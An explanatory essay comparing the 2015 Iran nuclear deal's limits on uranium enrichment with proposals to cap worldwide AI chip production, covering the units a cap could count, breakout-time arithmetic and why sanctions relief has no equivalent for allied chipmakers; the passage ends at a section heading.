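# Capping Iran's uranium enrichment and capping allied chip industries: how the two differ

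## The two caps: Iran's enrichment and the world's AI chips

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, which produces fuel for power stations and, if taken further, the explosive material for nuclear bombs. In return, the other parties agreed to lift sanctions that had cut Iran off from much of the world's oil trade and banking system.

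Some researchers and campaigners now want governments to cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, in order to slow or stop the development of AI systems they regard as dangerous. Enriched uranium and AI chips both have peaceful uses, and both are so hard to make that production happens at a handful of sites, which inspectors could in principle monitor. But Iran in 2015 was a single government under heavy sanctions, running its own enrichment program. Most AI chips come from profitable companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, and nobody has sanctioned those places for making them.

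### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. About 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. To raise the share of uranium-235, a plant converts the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, upright cylinders that spin very fast. The spin drives the heavier molecules toward the wall, and the machine draws off gas from nearer the center, which contains slightly more uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only a little, so operators connect them in cascades, where each stage passes its output to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a research institute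 in Washington, puts the level for weapons at 90 percent.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 4 percent. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium must remove about 810 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67 percent, and only about 180 more to reach 90 percent. Measured in separative work, the industry's standard measure of enrichment effort, a plant that has made reactor fuel has done roughly 70 percent of the work of making bomb material, and the same machines can do the rest.

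A ban on weapons-grade uranium would not by itself have kept Iran far from a bomb. The key measure is breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after dropping its limits, to make enough material for one weapon. Breakout time is shorter when the state has more centrifuges or a larger stock of low-enriched uranium to feed into them.

### What Iran accepted and what it received

The negotiators in Vienna therefore limited several quantities at once. E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), as the official text is known (E3/EU+3 is diplomats' shorthand for the six powers and the EU), contains these main limits:

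| Object | Iran's commitment | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment plant | No more than 5,060, all of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | No more than 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Under 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, at up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Fordow, a second enrichment site | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
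| Reprocessing of spent fuel, the route to plutonium | None, apart from medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |

The stock limit allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, some 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one bomb. Iran could have enriched its entire permitted stock to weapons grade and still held less than a third of that amount. It had to dilute anything above the limit or sell it abroad at international prices in exchange for natural uranium.

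Iran put its surplus centrifuges at Natanz into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy them. It could replace a broken centrifuge only with another of the same type. The parties also restricted research on newer centrifuges, since a few hundred efficient machines can do the work of several thousand old ones. Inspectors received a long-term presence in the country, with the right to monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and to keep centrifuge rotors and bellows under surveillance for 20. These periods outlast the production limits, so for some years Iran would have been free to expand while the IAEA still watched its supply of uranium and machine parts. In the preface, the parties anticipated that Iran's program would gradually grow into a commercial one.

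In exchange, Iran got relief from UN, EU and US sanctions. The UN Security Council ended its seven earlier resolutions on the Iranian nuclear issue. The EU ended its bans on importing Iranian oil and gas, insuring Iranian trade, and providing many Iranian banks with financial messaging services such as SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment orders. The United States stopped applying its nuclear-related sanctions on Iran's oil sales, banks, shipping and currency, and agreed to allow sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets and foodstuffs. All this was to take effect when the IAEA verified that Iran had carried out its first set of nuclear steps, so neither side had to go first on trust. The United States later withdrew. Iran began dropping its commitments step by step in May 2019 and abandoned them entirely in February 2021, according to an IAEA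 report cited by Ford (2025).

In point xi of the deal's preamble, the parties declared that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state" or for the principles of international law, which bears directly on any attempt to reuse the deal. Six days after the parties concluded the deal in Vienna, the UN Security Council adopted the same statement as a decision in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The resolution also includes snapback, a procedure that restores the old sanctions and that no permanent member can veto. The no-precedent decision would stay in force even if snapback ended most of the resolution's other provisions.

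The parties gave no reason for the clause. Presumably, Iran wanted the limits to count as a temporary exception, after which the world would treat it like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and other countries had their own industries to protect. Germany, which was a party to the deal, and Japan, which was not, both enrich uranium without a comparable international cap.

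The clause prevents anyone from claiming that Iran's limits bind other countries, but it does not stop negotiators from copying a good design. The Carnegie Endowment argued a year after the deal that governments could still cite it when a new country wanted to enrich, and could ask that country to keep its production in proportion to its real civilian needs. That seems right for countries that wish to begin enriching, which would be giving up plans. The chipmaking countries would have to give up output from existing factories, and a diplomat who told them that Iran had accepted something similar would be using the deal in the way its parties disclaimed.

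### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Developers train and run AI systems on AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. The best known in recent years has been Nvidia's H100. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and developers link many thousands to train one leading model.

Making an accelerator takes several steps, and few companies can do any of them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips and contracts out the manufacturing. A factory called a fab then prints the circuits of the main processor, the logic chip, onto a wafer, a thin silicon disc that holds dozens of these processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips in 2025, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent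 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They add that most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants supported. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest layers.

Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron dominate HBM production, and all three also make the ordinary memory used in phones and computers. Micron has memory plants in Japan and Taiwan. Japanese companies matter more as suppliers of silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and production machinery to the rest of the industry.

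Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, close enough together to work as one device. TSMC does most of this too, and contractors in Taiwan and elsewhere do some of it. Finally, assemblers test the finished accelerators and mount them on boards and in servers. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of that work, partly in plants in Mexico and the United States.

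Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips. A cap that covered only Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States would leave that supply chain free to grow.

Even with this caveat, the industry is concentrated enough to make the comparison with Natanz plausible. A limit at two or three Taiwanese plants, or at three memory makers, would restrict most of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues conclude that monitoring production would be relatively easy and that a secret copy of the supply chain would be hard to build. Their figures are rounded market shares rather than a plant-by-plant inventory, but few people dispute the concentration they describe.

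### The proposals to limit output

These figures come from the most detailed proposal, a full draft of an international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, with commentary on each article. MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which the researchers think may take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

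A production limit is a secondary part of the draft. The draft would ban training AI models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the leading edge in mid-2025. It would also require every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in facilities open to inspectors. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

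Under paragraph 7 of Article VI, "the Executive Council may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" to keep any country from building enough manufacturing capacity to break out quickly. The Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would aim to leave room for replacing aging chips and for a modest expansion in approved uses, and to prevent stockpiles that would shorten a country's path to superintelligence after it left the agreement.

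The chip cap follows the same reasoning as the Iran deal. Both are based on the idea that production determines how much warning the rest of the world would get, and both allow civilian use within limits. Iran could replace broken centrifuges, and chip buyers could replace old accelerators.

The differences in drafting are large, though. Iran's limits came with exact numbers and end dates. Paragraph 7 has neither, and it does not specify the unit in which the Council would count chips. The Council could set limits later but might never do so. The paragraph also names capacity as the danger but limits output. Iran had to take its surplus centrifuges out of service, but a fab that cuts output to stay within its quota could later return to full production. Scher and colleagues cover part of this risk in another article, which would require a departing state to surrender or disable its advanced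 chipmaking equipment. Article VI provides no payment to the companies or countries whose sales the limit would reduce.

Scher and colleagues also considered stricter limits. If monitoring proved infeasible, they write, governments could ban the production of new AI chips. If the world dismantled its existing chips and the industry behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would be a very long breakout time. They decided against these measures because chips are very valuable for uses they consider safe, and because they expect inspections to work. Their case for a loose cap thus depends on their confidence in monitoring, and someone who doubted that inspectors could tell permitted from forbidden uses would have reason to want a much tighter one.

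A second proposal comes from a group that includes Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on computing power that would let governments stop dangerous training runs. They list production caps and quotas alongside export controls, chip registers and hardware that shuts itself off after a set amount of computation. The group took most of these mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, so the two proposals are not really independent evidence of support for a production cap.

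Other plans for international control of AI hardware set different limits. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that fail to meet safety inspections. This would restrict who receives chips but not how many are made. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for an agreement among the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip manufacturing, and for an agency that would set limits on computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that international proposals of this kind are at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough.

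No published proposal for a chip cap appears to be modeled on the Iran deal. The usual models are the NPT, with its IAEA inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Al Ramiah and colleagues add the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. Scher and colleagues mention the Iran deal under Article XII, which concerns sanctions and the use of force against violators. They use Iran there to show that states have used pressure to stop a dangerous program, but they do not cite it in support of the production limit.

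The deal also plays only a small part in work on how to verify AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats it as an episode of non-compliance in the IAEA's history, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) mentions it in passing as an agreement that was not a formal treaty.

The comparison is still worth making, because a chip cap would have to limit the output of a lawful civilian industry, and the favored models don't do that. The NPT forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapon outright. The Iran deal set numerical limits on enrichment and had inspectors verify them, and the parties openly negotiated what Iran would get in return.

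In 2026 the debate about slowing AI moved from research papers to heads of government, but it has mostly been about how fast companies develop models and much less about how many chips fabs make. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in September for the industry to pace its most advanced work. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao also reported that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach.

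A cap on chips would be harder to agree on than a slower pace of development because the places that make the chips would also have to consent. Iran agreed to its limits because the other parties could offer sanctions relief. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are not under such sanctions, so it is unclear which parts of the Iran bargain would apply to them and what would have to replace sanctions relief.

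## One product or many: what each cap has to count

A production cap needs a unit, ideally one that rises and falls with the danger the parties want to limit. For enrichment, the negotiators could count uranium-235. Chipmakers make thousands of different products on shared equipment, and every possible unit for a chip cap either misses some AI chips or includes goods that nobody wants to limit.

### From kilograms of gas to bombs

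The deal's stock limit converts easily into a number of bombs. The limit is 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the gas by weight, because each molecule has one uranium atom, with an atomic weight of about 238, and six fluorine atoms of 19 each. The limit therefore allows about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235. That is less than a third of the 25 kg the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

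The real margin was somewhat wider, because enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste comes out at the concentration of natural uranium, a plant needs about 835 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, four times what Iran could keep, to produce weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

A centrifuge count can be converted into bomb-making capacity in a similar way. An IR-1 does a little under one unit of separative work a year, so Iran's 5,060 machines could do roughly 4,500 units a year. Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, or about 4,400 starting from the permitted stock. Breakout time, the time needed to make that much, is therefore about a year. A negotiator who wanted 18 months could have calculated that Iran would have to cut its centrifuges to about 3,300.

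The 25 kg figure is partly a convention. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the agency's definition as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing and differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the figure is about eight times too high. If that is right, about 3 kg is enough, and Iran's permitted stock held material for roughly two bombs. This is a serious objection to the size of the stock limit but not to its unit, because the limit could be lowered in proportion. Both sides of the dispute accept that there is some mass of uranium below which no explosion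 is possible.

The parties still had to decide which uranium counted. According to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*, Iran reportedly came close to the limit in early 2017, before the parties reclassified a large amount stuck in pipes as unrecoverable. The IAEA's report from that February, published by Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2017), put the remaining stock at 101.7 kg. The Iran Primer compares this with the 300 kg limit, but the 101.7 kg is the weight of uranium and the 300 kg is the weight of gas, so Iran was at half its limit, not a third. When the stock and the limit are in the same unit, even small breaches show up. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA measured 205.0 kg of uranium, about 1 percent over the limit of 202.8 kg, and reported that Iran had exceeded it.

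Enrichment also has civilian uses, and the deal allowed for them through exceptions. Besides fuel for power reactors, Iran needed fuel enriched to just under 20 percent for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Fuel assemblies from Russia for Russian-supplied reactors did not count toward the 300 kg. If Iran could not buy material for the Tehran reactor commercially, the other parties would supply it in batches of about 5 kg, each only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had made the previous batch into fuel. At Fordow, Iran could use up to 348 centrifuges to make stable isotopes, which are not radioactive.

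These exceptions caused little difficulty because there were few civilian users and they had suppliers abroad. Under a worldwide cap on chips, users would have no outside supplier, because the capped countries supply everyone else.

### Counting wafers

Chip factories measure their capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. Each generation of manufacturing process, called a node, is labeled in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer processes with denser circuits. A cap could limit wafer starts at advanced nodes, which would cover the logic chips in leading accelerators.

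The trouble is that a fab can print almost any design on the same wafer. Engineers estimate how many rectangular chips, or dies, fit on a round wafer with a standard formula:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The formula divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so a 300 mm wafer gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. For a phone processor of 100 square millimeters, the result is 706.9 − 66.6, or about 640. A cap that takes away 1,000 wafers a month could remove 63,000 accelerators, 640,000 phone processors or some mixture of the two.

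Defects widen the gap, since a large die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model with an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 44 percent of the accelerator dies and 90 percent of the phone dies would work. A wafer would then yield 28 working accelerator dies or about 580 working phone dies. In practice the gap is narrower, because accelerator designers include spare circuits and sell chips with the faulty parts switched off.

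Under a wafer cap, the fabs and their customers would decide which chips to drop, and they would probably not drop accelerators. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a full wafer of them, before defects, sold for nearly $2 million. Even if only half the accelerator dies worked, a phone processor would have to sell for more than $1,500 to bring in as much per wafer. Those prices include memory and packaging as well as the logic die, but the difference in revenue per wafer is too big for that to matter much. A cap on advanced wafers would probably reduce the supply of chips for phones, laptops and cars well before it made accelerators scarce, unless governments also told fabs which chips to make.

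There are already signs of this squeeze without any cap. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei described AI demand as extremely robust, while rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products.

A wafer cap would also loosen over time, because each new generation of chips would get more computing power from the same number of wafers. TSMC plans to begin volume production on its A14 process in 2028. It expects A14 to fit nearly 20 percent more circuitry into the same area than its 2-nanometer process does, and to run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power.

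### How much of the output goes to AI

TSMC's revenue breakdown gives a rough idea of how much a wafer cap would restrict besides AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing supplied 68 percent of the company's revenue and smartphones 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Processes of 7 nanometers and below brought in 79 percent of wafer revenue. The high-performance share was 57 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*.

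Besides AI chips, high-performance computing includes other processors and networking chips, only some of which go into AI data centers. The figures are also shares of revenue, and customers who buy packaging with their wafers account for a larger share of revenue than of wafers. If every high-performance chip came from an advanced process, the category would make up about 86 percent of advanced sales (68 divided by 79). AI's share of the wafers must be lower than that, but TSMC's categories don't show how much lower.

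Memory is harder to divide between AI and other uses. HBM goes mostly into accelerators, but AI data centers also buy large amounts of the ordinary memory found in phones and personal computers. Counting only HBM stacks would therefore understate AI's share of the memory industry's output.

Fabs can also move production between uses. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* described a fairly clear split in 2025, with Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips made on the 5-nanometer family and Apple's and MediaTek's chips on 3-nanometer lines. A cap on 5-nanometer wafers would then have mostly affected AI chips. But by July 2026, TSMC was converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production and shifting capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. Wei said that all kinds of AI data center processors used the same leading-edge technologies, and that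 TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers among them.

A fab can switch products within one process mostly by printing another customer's design, and the finished wafers come out a few months later. Adding capacity takes much longer. In October 2026, TSMC announced a new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. So a government could expect the total number of wafers to change fairly slowly, but it could not rely on today's split between AI and other chips to last even a year.

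### Counting accelerators, memory or packages

A cap could instead count finished accelerators. That would exclude chips for phones and cars, and fabs could use the wafers they no longer need for accelerators to make other chips. But the makers decide how much goes into each accelerator. Current packages hold several logic dies and keep growing. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. Such a cap would give Nvidia a strong incentive to sell fewer, larger accelerators.

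Centrifuges also vary greatly in output, so the Iran negotiators fixed the model, the IR-1, as well as the number. Governments could freeze accelerator designs in the same way, so that the number of chips would indicate their total computing power. But hospitals, banks and research laboratories would then have to do without cheaper and more efficient chips for as long as the cap lasted. Iran gave up better centrifuges too, though it had little commercial use for them at the time.

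A unit count also needs a definition of an accelerator. Scher and colleagues include hardware not designed for AI that users can effectively repurpose for it. Graphics cards for video games and film production do much of the same arithmetic. A cap that includes them also restricts supply to gamers and studios, but leaving them out gives AI developers an incentive to buy them in bulk.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is easier to count, because three large firms make most of it and nearly all leading accelerators use it. A cap on HBM would probably not harm phone and computer buyers and might help them. HBM takes up much more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so a manufacturer held to a quota would have room to make more ordinary memory. Outside AI, the cap would mainly affect some scientific supercomputers.

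The quota would have to count gigabytes, not stacks, or makers would build taller stacks. Even then it would miss accelerators that use ordinary memory or memory built into the processor. Those designs have had a small share of the market so far, but a limit on HBM would make them more attractive. Scher and colleagues consider memory a less important measure of an AI chip than the number of operations it performs per second, which suggests developers could partly get around an HBM cap by using chips with less memory.

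Supply was tightest in packaging in mid-2026. Wei told analysts that TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. A cap on packaging would therefore restrict production at once, whereas a wafer cap set slightly above current output might have no effect. A packaging cap could also restrict server processors and networking chips that use the same packaging methods.

But packaging is also the easiest bottleneck to widen. TSMC planned to spend 70 to 80 percent of its $60 to $64 billion capital budget for 2026 on advanced wafer processes and 10 to 20 percent, or at most about $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and similar items. A rival could enter packaging for far less money than wafer fabrication. When analysts on the July call asked about a competing technology, Intel's EMIB-T, Wei welcomed it because it would relieve the shortage and let TSMC sell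 more wafers. A packaging quota would therefore have to cover every company with a workable method, including new ones.

### Counting computing performance

The best unit for a chip cap is probably computing performance, added up over all the chips a country makes. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, a score known as total processing performance. A country could fill a quota of one million H100-equivalents with a million H100s or with fewer, more powerful chips. Makers would gain nothing by using larger packages or newer nodes, because the extra performance would count against the quota.

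Performance is an incomplete measure, though, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter when thousands of chips work on one model. A cap on performance also needs a floor, since phone and laptop processors do AI arithmetic too and nobody wants to count them all. Designers would then aim for just under the floor, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China that stayed within the performance limits the United States placed on exports in 2022. A floor low enough to prevent this would bring game consoles and workstations into the quota.

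All these units involve a trade-off between how reliably governments can measure them and how well they match the danger. Wafer starts are hard to disguise, but counting them takes in half the electronics industry. Performance is much closer to what worries supporters of a cap, but it requires a list of covered products that someone would have to update every time designers changed their chips.

### Telling AI chips apart

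Scher and colleagues expect monitoring AI chip production to have "relatively small spillover effects" on other goods. They acknowledge that some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips, but argue that AI chips are easy to tell apart from these because current ones have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

Being able to tell accelerators from phone processors helps inspectors, who can follow the accelerators to data centers and ignore the phone processors made on the same line. A cap raises a different problem because the same factories make both. How much the distinction helps there depends on what the cap counts. If governments cap accelerators or their total performance, fabs can use the freed wafers for phones, and phone buyers gain in the short run. If governments cap wafers, phone buyers lose out however easy accelerators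 are to recognize.

Over time, even a cap on accelerators would affect other chips. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in response to AI demand, and phone makers use the processes this money pays for. If TSMC earned less from AI, the next generation of phone chips might arrive later or cost more.

In the MIRI draft's notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues write that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their monitoring rule depends on the total capacity of a cluster. Inspectors can apply that rule in a data center by adding up what is in the building, but not at a factory, which ships single chips that may or may not end up in a cluster. A production cap would therefore need the product definition that the draft leaves to an annex.

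They also describe their test as a snapshot and say that chip designs will change. A cap would speed up that change because a chipmaker's sales would depend on not looking like an AI chipmaker, whereas under monitoring alone it has little reason to avoid looking like one.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the need to verify nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the likely similarities between nuclear and AI agreements. Uranium also passes through many forms and plants, but inspectors can measure every form by its kilograms of uranium and its percentage of uranium-235. Gaming cards, server processors and accelerators share no ingredient that makes them more dangerous the more of it they contain. Performance is the closest equivalent, but it measures what a chip can do for any purpose.

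### Thresholds and continuous value

Even if governments agreed to count in H100-equivalents, they would still have to pick a number. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, helps explain why this would be harder than for Iran. It argues that the strategic value of a first nuclear weapon is binary, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat the country that has it. It cites the Israeli and US strikes on Natanz and Fordow in June 2025 as evidence of how much weight governments attach to that step. It sees AI as more like aircraft carriers or electricity, whose usefulness depends on how good they are and how much of them a country has.

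If this is right, no quantity of chips corresponds to 25 kg of uranium-235. A country with 10 percent more computing power has somewhat better AI, or can serve more users, and the same goes for the next 10 percent.

The writers concede that superintelligence might create a binary effect by giving its first developer a lasting advantage, though they call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. MIRI's researchers believe such a threshold exists. But setting a cap also requires knowing where the threshold is, and Scher and colleagues offer little more on that than their critics. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities. They chose 10^24 operations as a cautious limit, and the draft allows officials to change it.

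The lead time that a cap would buy depends heavily on this unknown. Ignoring losses from connecting many chips, the calculation is simple:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working at 8-bit precision reaches about half its theoretical speed, which gives roughly 10^15 useful operations per second. On that assumption:

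| Operations needed for a dangerous model | With 100,000 H100-equivalents | With 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed limit) | Under 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^26 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^28 | 3.2 years | 117 days |

A hundred thousand H100-equivalents is the size of one very large data center. If danger begins near MIRI's limit, no production cap that leaves room for ordinary commercial AI can provide useful warning, because the accelerators from a single wafer, before defects, could reach 10^24 operations in about six months. If danger begins at 10^28, even a fairly generous cap would give months or years of warning. For Iran, the equivalent uncertainty, over the size of a bomb, was a factor of eight. For chips it is a factor of 10,000 or more, and the threshold falls as developers learn to train better models with less computation. For this reason, Scher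 and colleagues would ban some research into more efficient training.

The table describes the stock of chips in use, while MIRI's clause would limit annual production. The stock is roughly the yearly output multiplied by the years a chip stays in service, so a quota of 250,000 H100-equivalents a year would build up to a million if chips lasted four years. Iran's limits covered both the stock of uranium and the machines that could add to it, so the maximum stock was clear from the start.

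If AI's risks grow gradually with computing power, a chip cap could still do some good. Limits on fish catches and carbon emissions help even though no single number marks the start of disaster. The parties to the Iran deal could argue about how much warning they wanted and then calculate how many centrifuges that allowed. Governments negotiating a chip cap, by contrast, would have no agreed figure to calculate from, and a producing country could reasonably ask why its quota should not be 10 percent higher.

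## What each side gives up, and what Iran was paid

The centrifuges Iran kept at Natanz, with a capacity of about 4,500 separative work units a year, had very little commercial value. Sanctions had cut off much of Iran's trade in oil, its most important export. By lifting them, the other parties could offer Iran something far more valuable than the enrichment it gave up, at little expense to themselves. A cap on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, by contrast, would restrict goods that are among the most profitable in the world, and there are no sanctions on these companies to lift in return.

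### What Iran's enrichment was worth commercially

Fuelling a power reactor for a year takes much more enrichment work than making a bomb. Starting from natural uranium, and leaving 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, a plant needs about 4.7 units of separative work for each kilogram of uranium at 3.67 percent. Iran's permitted machines could have made a little under a tonne of this uranium a year, containing about 35 kg of uranium-235.

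A kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 950 megawatt-days of heat if all of it fissions. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, roughly the size of Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, gives off about 3,000 megawatts of heat. The year's output would therefore last:

35 kg × 950 megawatt-days per kg ÷ 3,000 megawatts ≈ 11 days

Real reactors leave some uranium-235 unburned, but they also burn plutonium that forms in the fuel, so two weeks is a better estimate. To run such a reactor all year on uranium it enriched itself, Iran would have needed more than 100,000 IR-1 centrifuges.

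The price of enrichment hardly matters at this scale. At an illustrative $100 per unit of separative work, the permitted machines would have done $450,000 worth of enrichment a year, or $4.5 million worth at ten times that price. Iran's loss was the output of the machines it switched off or never built. If it had kept another 15,000 IR-1s running, they would have made about three more tonnes a year, or six weeks of fuel. That enrichment would have been worth about $1.3 million at the lower price.

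The deal also left Iran free to import fuel for its reactors. Iranian-made fuel had not yet met the international qualification standards for use in reactors, and the deal included help in meeting them. Iranian officials had long defended domestic enrichment as a way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. But *Iran's nuclear program is no bargain* (2013) points out that Iran's own uranium is scarce and low-grade, so a large program would have had to import uranium anyway.

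Iran arguably gave up 10 to 15 years of growth as well as a few tonnes of fuel, since new industries often lose money for years and the parties expected its program to become commercial eventually. But the program would have had to compete without a cost advantage, using machines that were already obsolete.

### How relief worked as payment

Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013), in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey*, put the cost of the program at well over $100 billion in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. They also highlight the construction cost of the Bushehr reactor, which took nearly four decades and almost $11 billion to build. Iran kept that reactor under the deal.

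Any such estimate depends on how much investment and trade Iran would otherwise have had, which nobody can observe, and this one dates from two years before the deal. But even if it were ten times too high, the losses would still be thousands of times the value of a year's output from the permitted centrifuges.

Most of what the other parties offered Iran in return for limits on enrichment was relief from earlier sanctions. From 2006 the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions against Iran's nuclear program, and the United States and the EU added much broader measures of their own. Iran sold less oil and had trouble moving the money it earned from the rest. In January 2016, after the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the first steps to limit its program, Iran regained access to markets it had used before.

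The United States agreed to stop restricting the transfer of Iranian revenues held abroad, which gave Iran the use of money it had already earned. Relief would also bring in new income each year from renewed oil sales, and would lower the cost of trading by easing access to insurance, shipping and investment.

The negotiators listed the activities that would become lawful again but put no dollar value on them, so the size of the payment depended on oil prices and how fast Iran could win back customers. For example, selling another million barrels a day at $40 a barrel would bring in $40 million a day, or $14.6 billion a year. One day of those sales would be worth nearly 90 years of enrichment by the permitted centrifuges, priced at $100 per unit.

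The governments that lifted the sanctions didn't pay these billions themselves. Buyers would pay for the oil, and the money held abroad already belonged to Iran. European insurers and shipping companies regained a customer, and aircraft makers could sell to Iranian airlines. The governments did give up some leverage, but not all of it. The United States at first agreed only to stop applying its main sanctions, which made the relief fairly easy to reverse. It would ask Congress to end them after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

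The bargain can be written as a simple inequality. Let *v* be the yearly value to Iran's leaders of the enrichment they give up, and *s* the yearly loss from the sanctions on offer for removal. Iran gains from a deal if:

s > v

The sanctioning governments pay almost none of *s*, because it comes from trade that they had been blocking.

For an ally that trades normally, *s* is zero. If a production cap costs it *L* a year, somebody has to provide at least *L* and bear the full cost. A government could make *s* positive by imposing tariffs or export controls and then offering to lift them, but this would harm the ally.

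Compared with its situation before the sanctions, Iran received very little. It regained the trade it used to have and accepted new limits on its enrichment. The main addition was help with its civilian nuclear program, including a partnership to rebuild its research reactor at Arak to a modern design, with Iran as owner and project manager. The relief looks large only when compared with Iran's situation under sanctions. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan already have normal trade, so they would compare any offer with that.

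### Why Iran had held out

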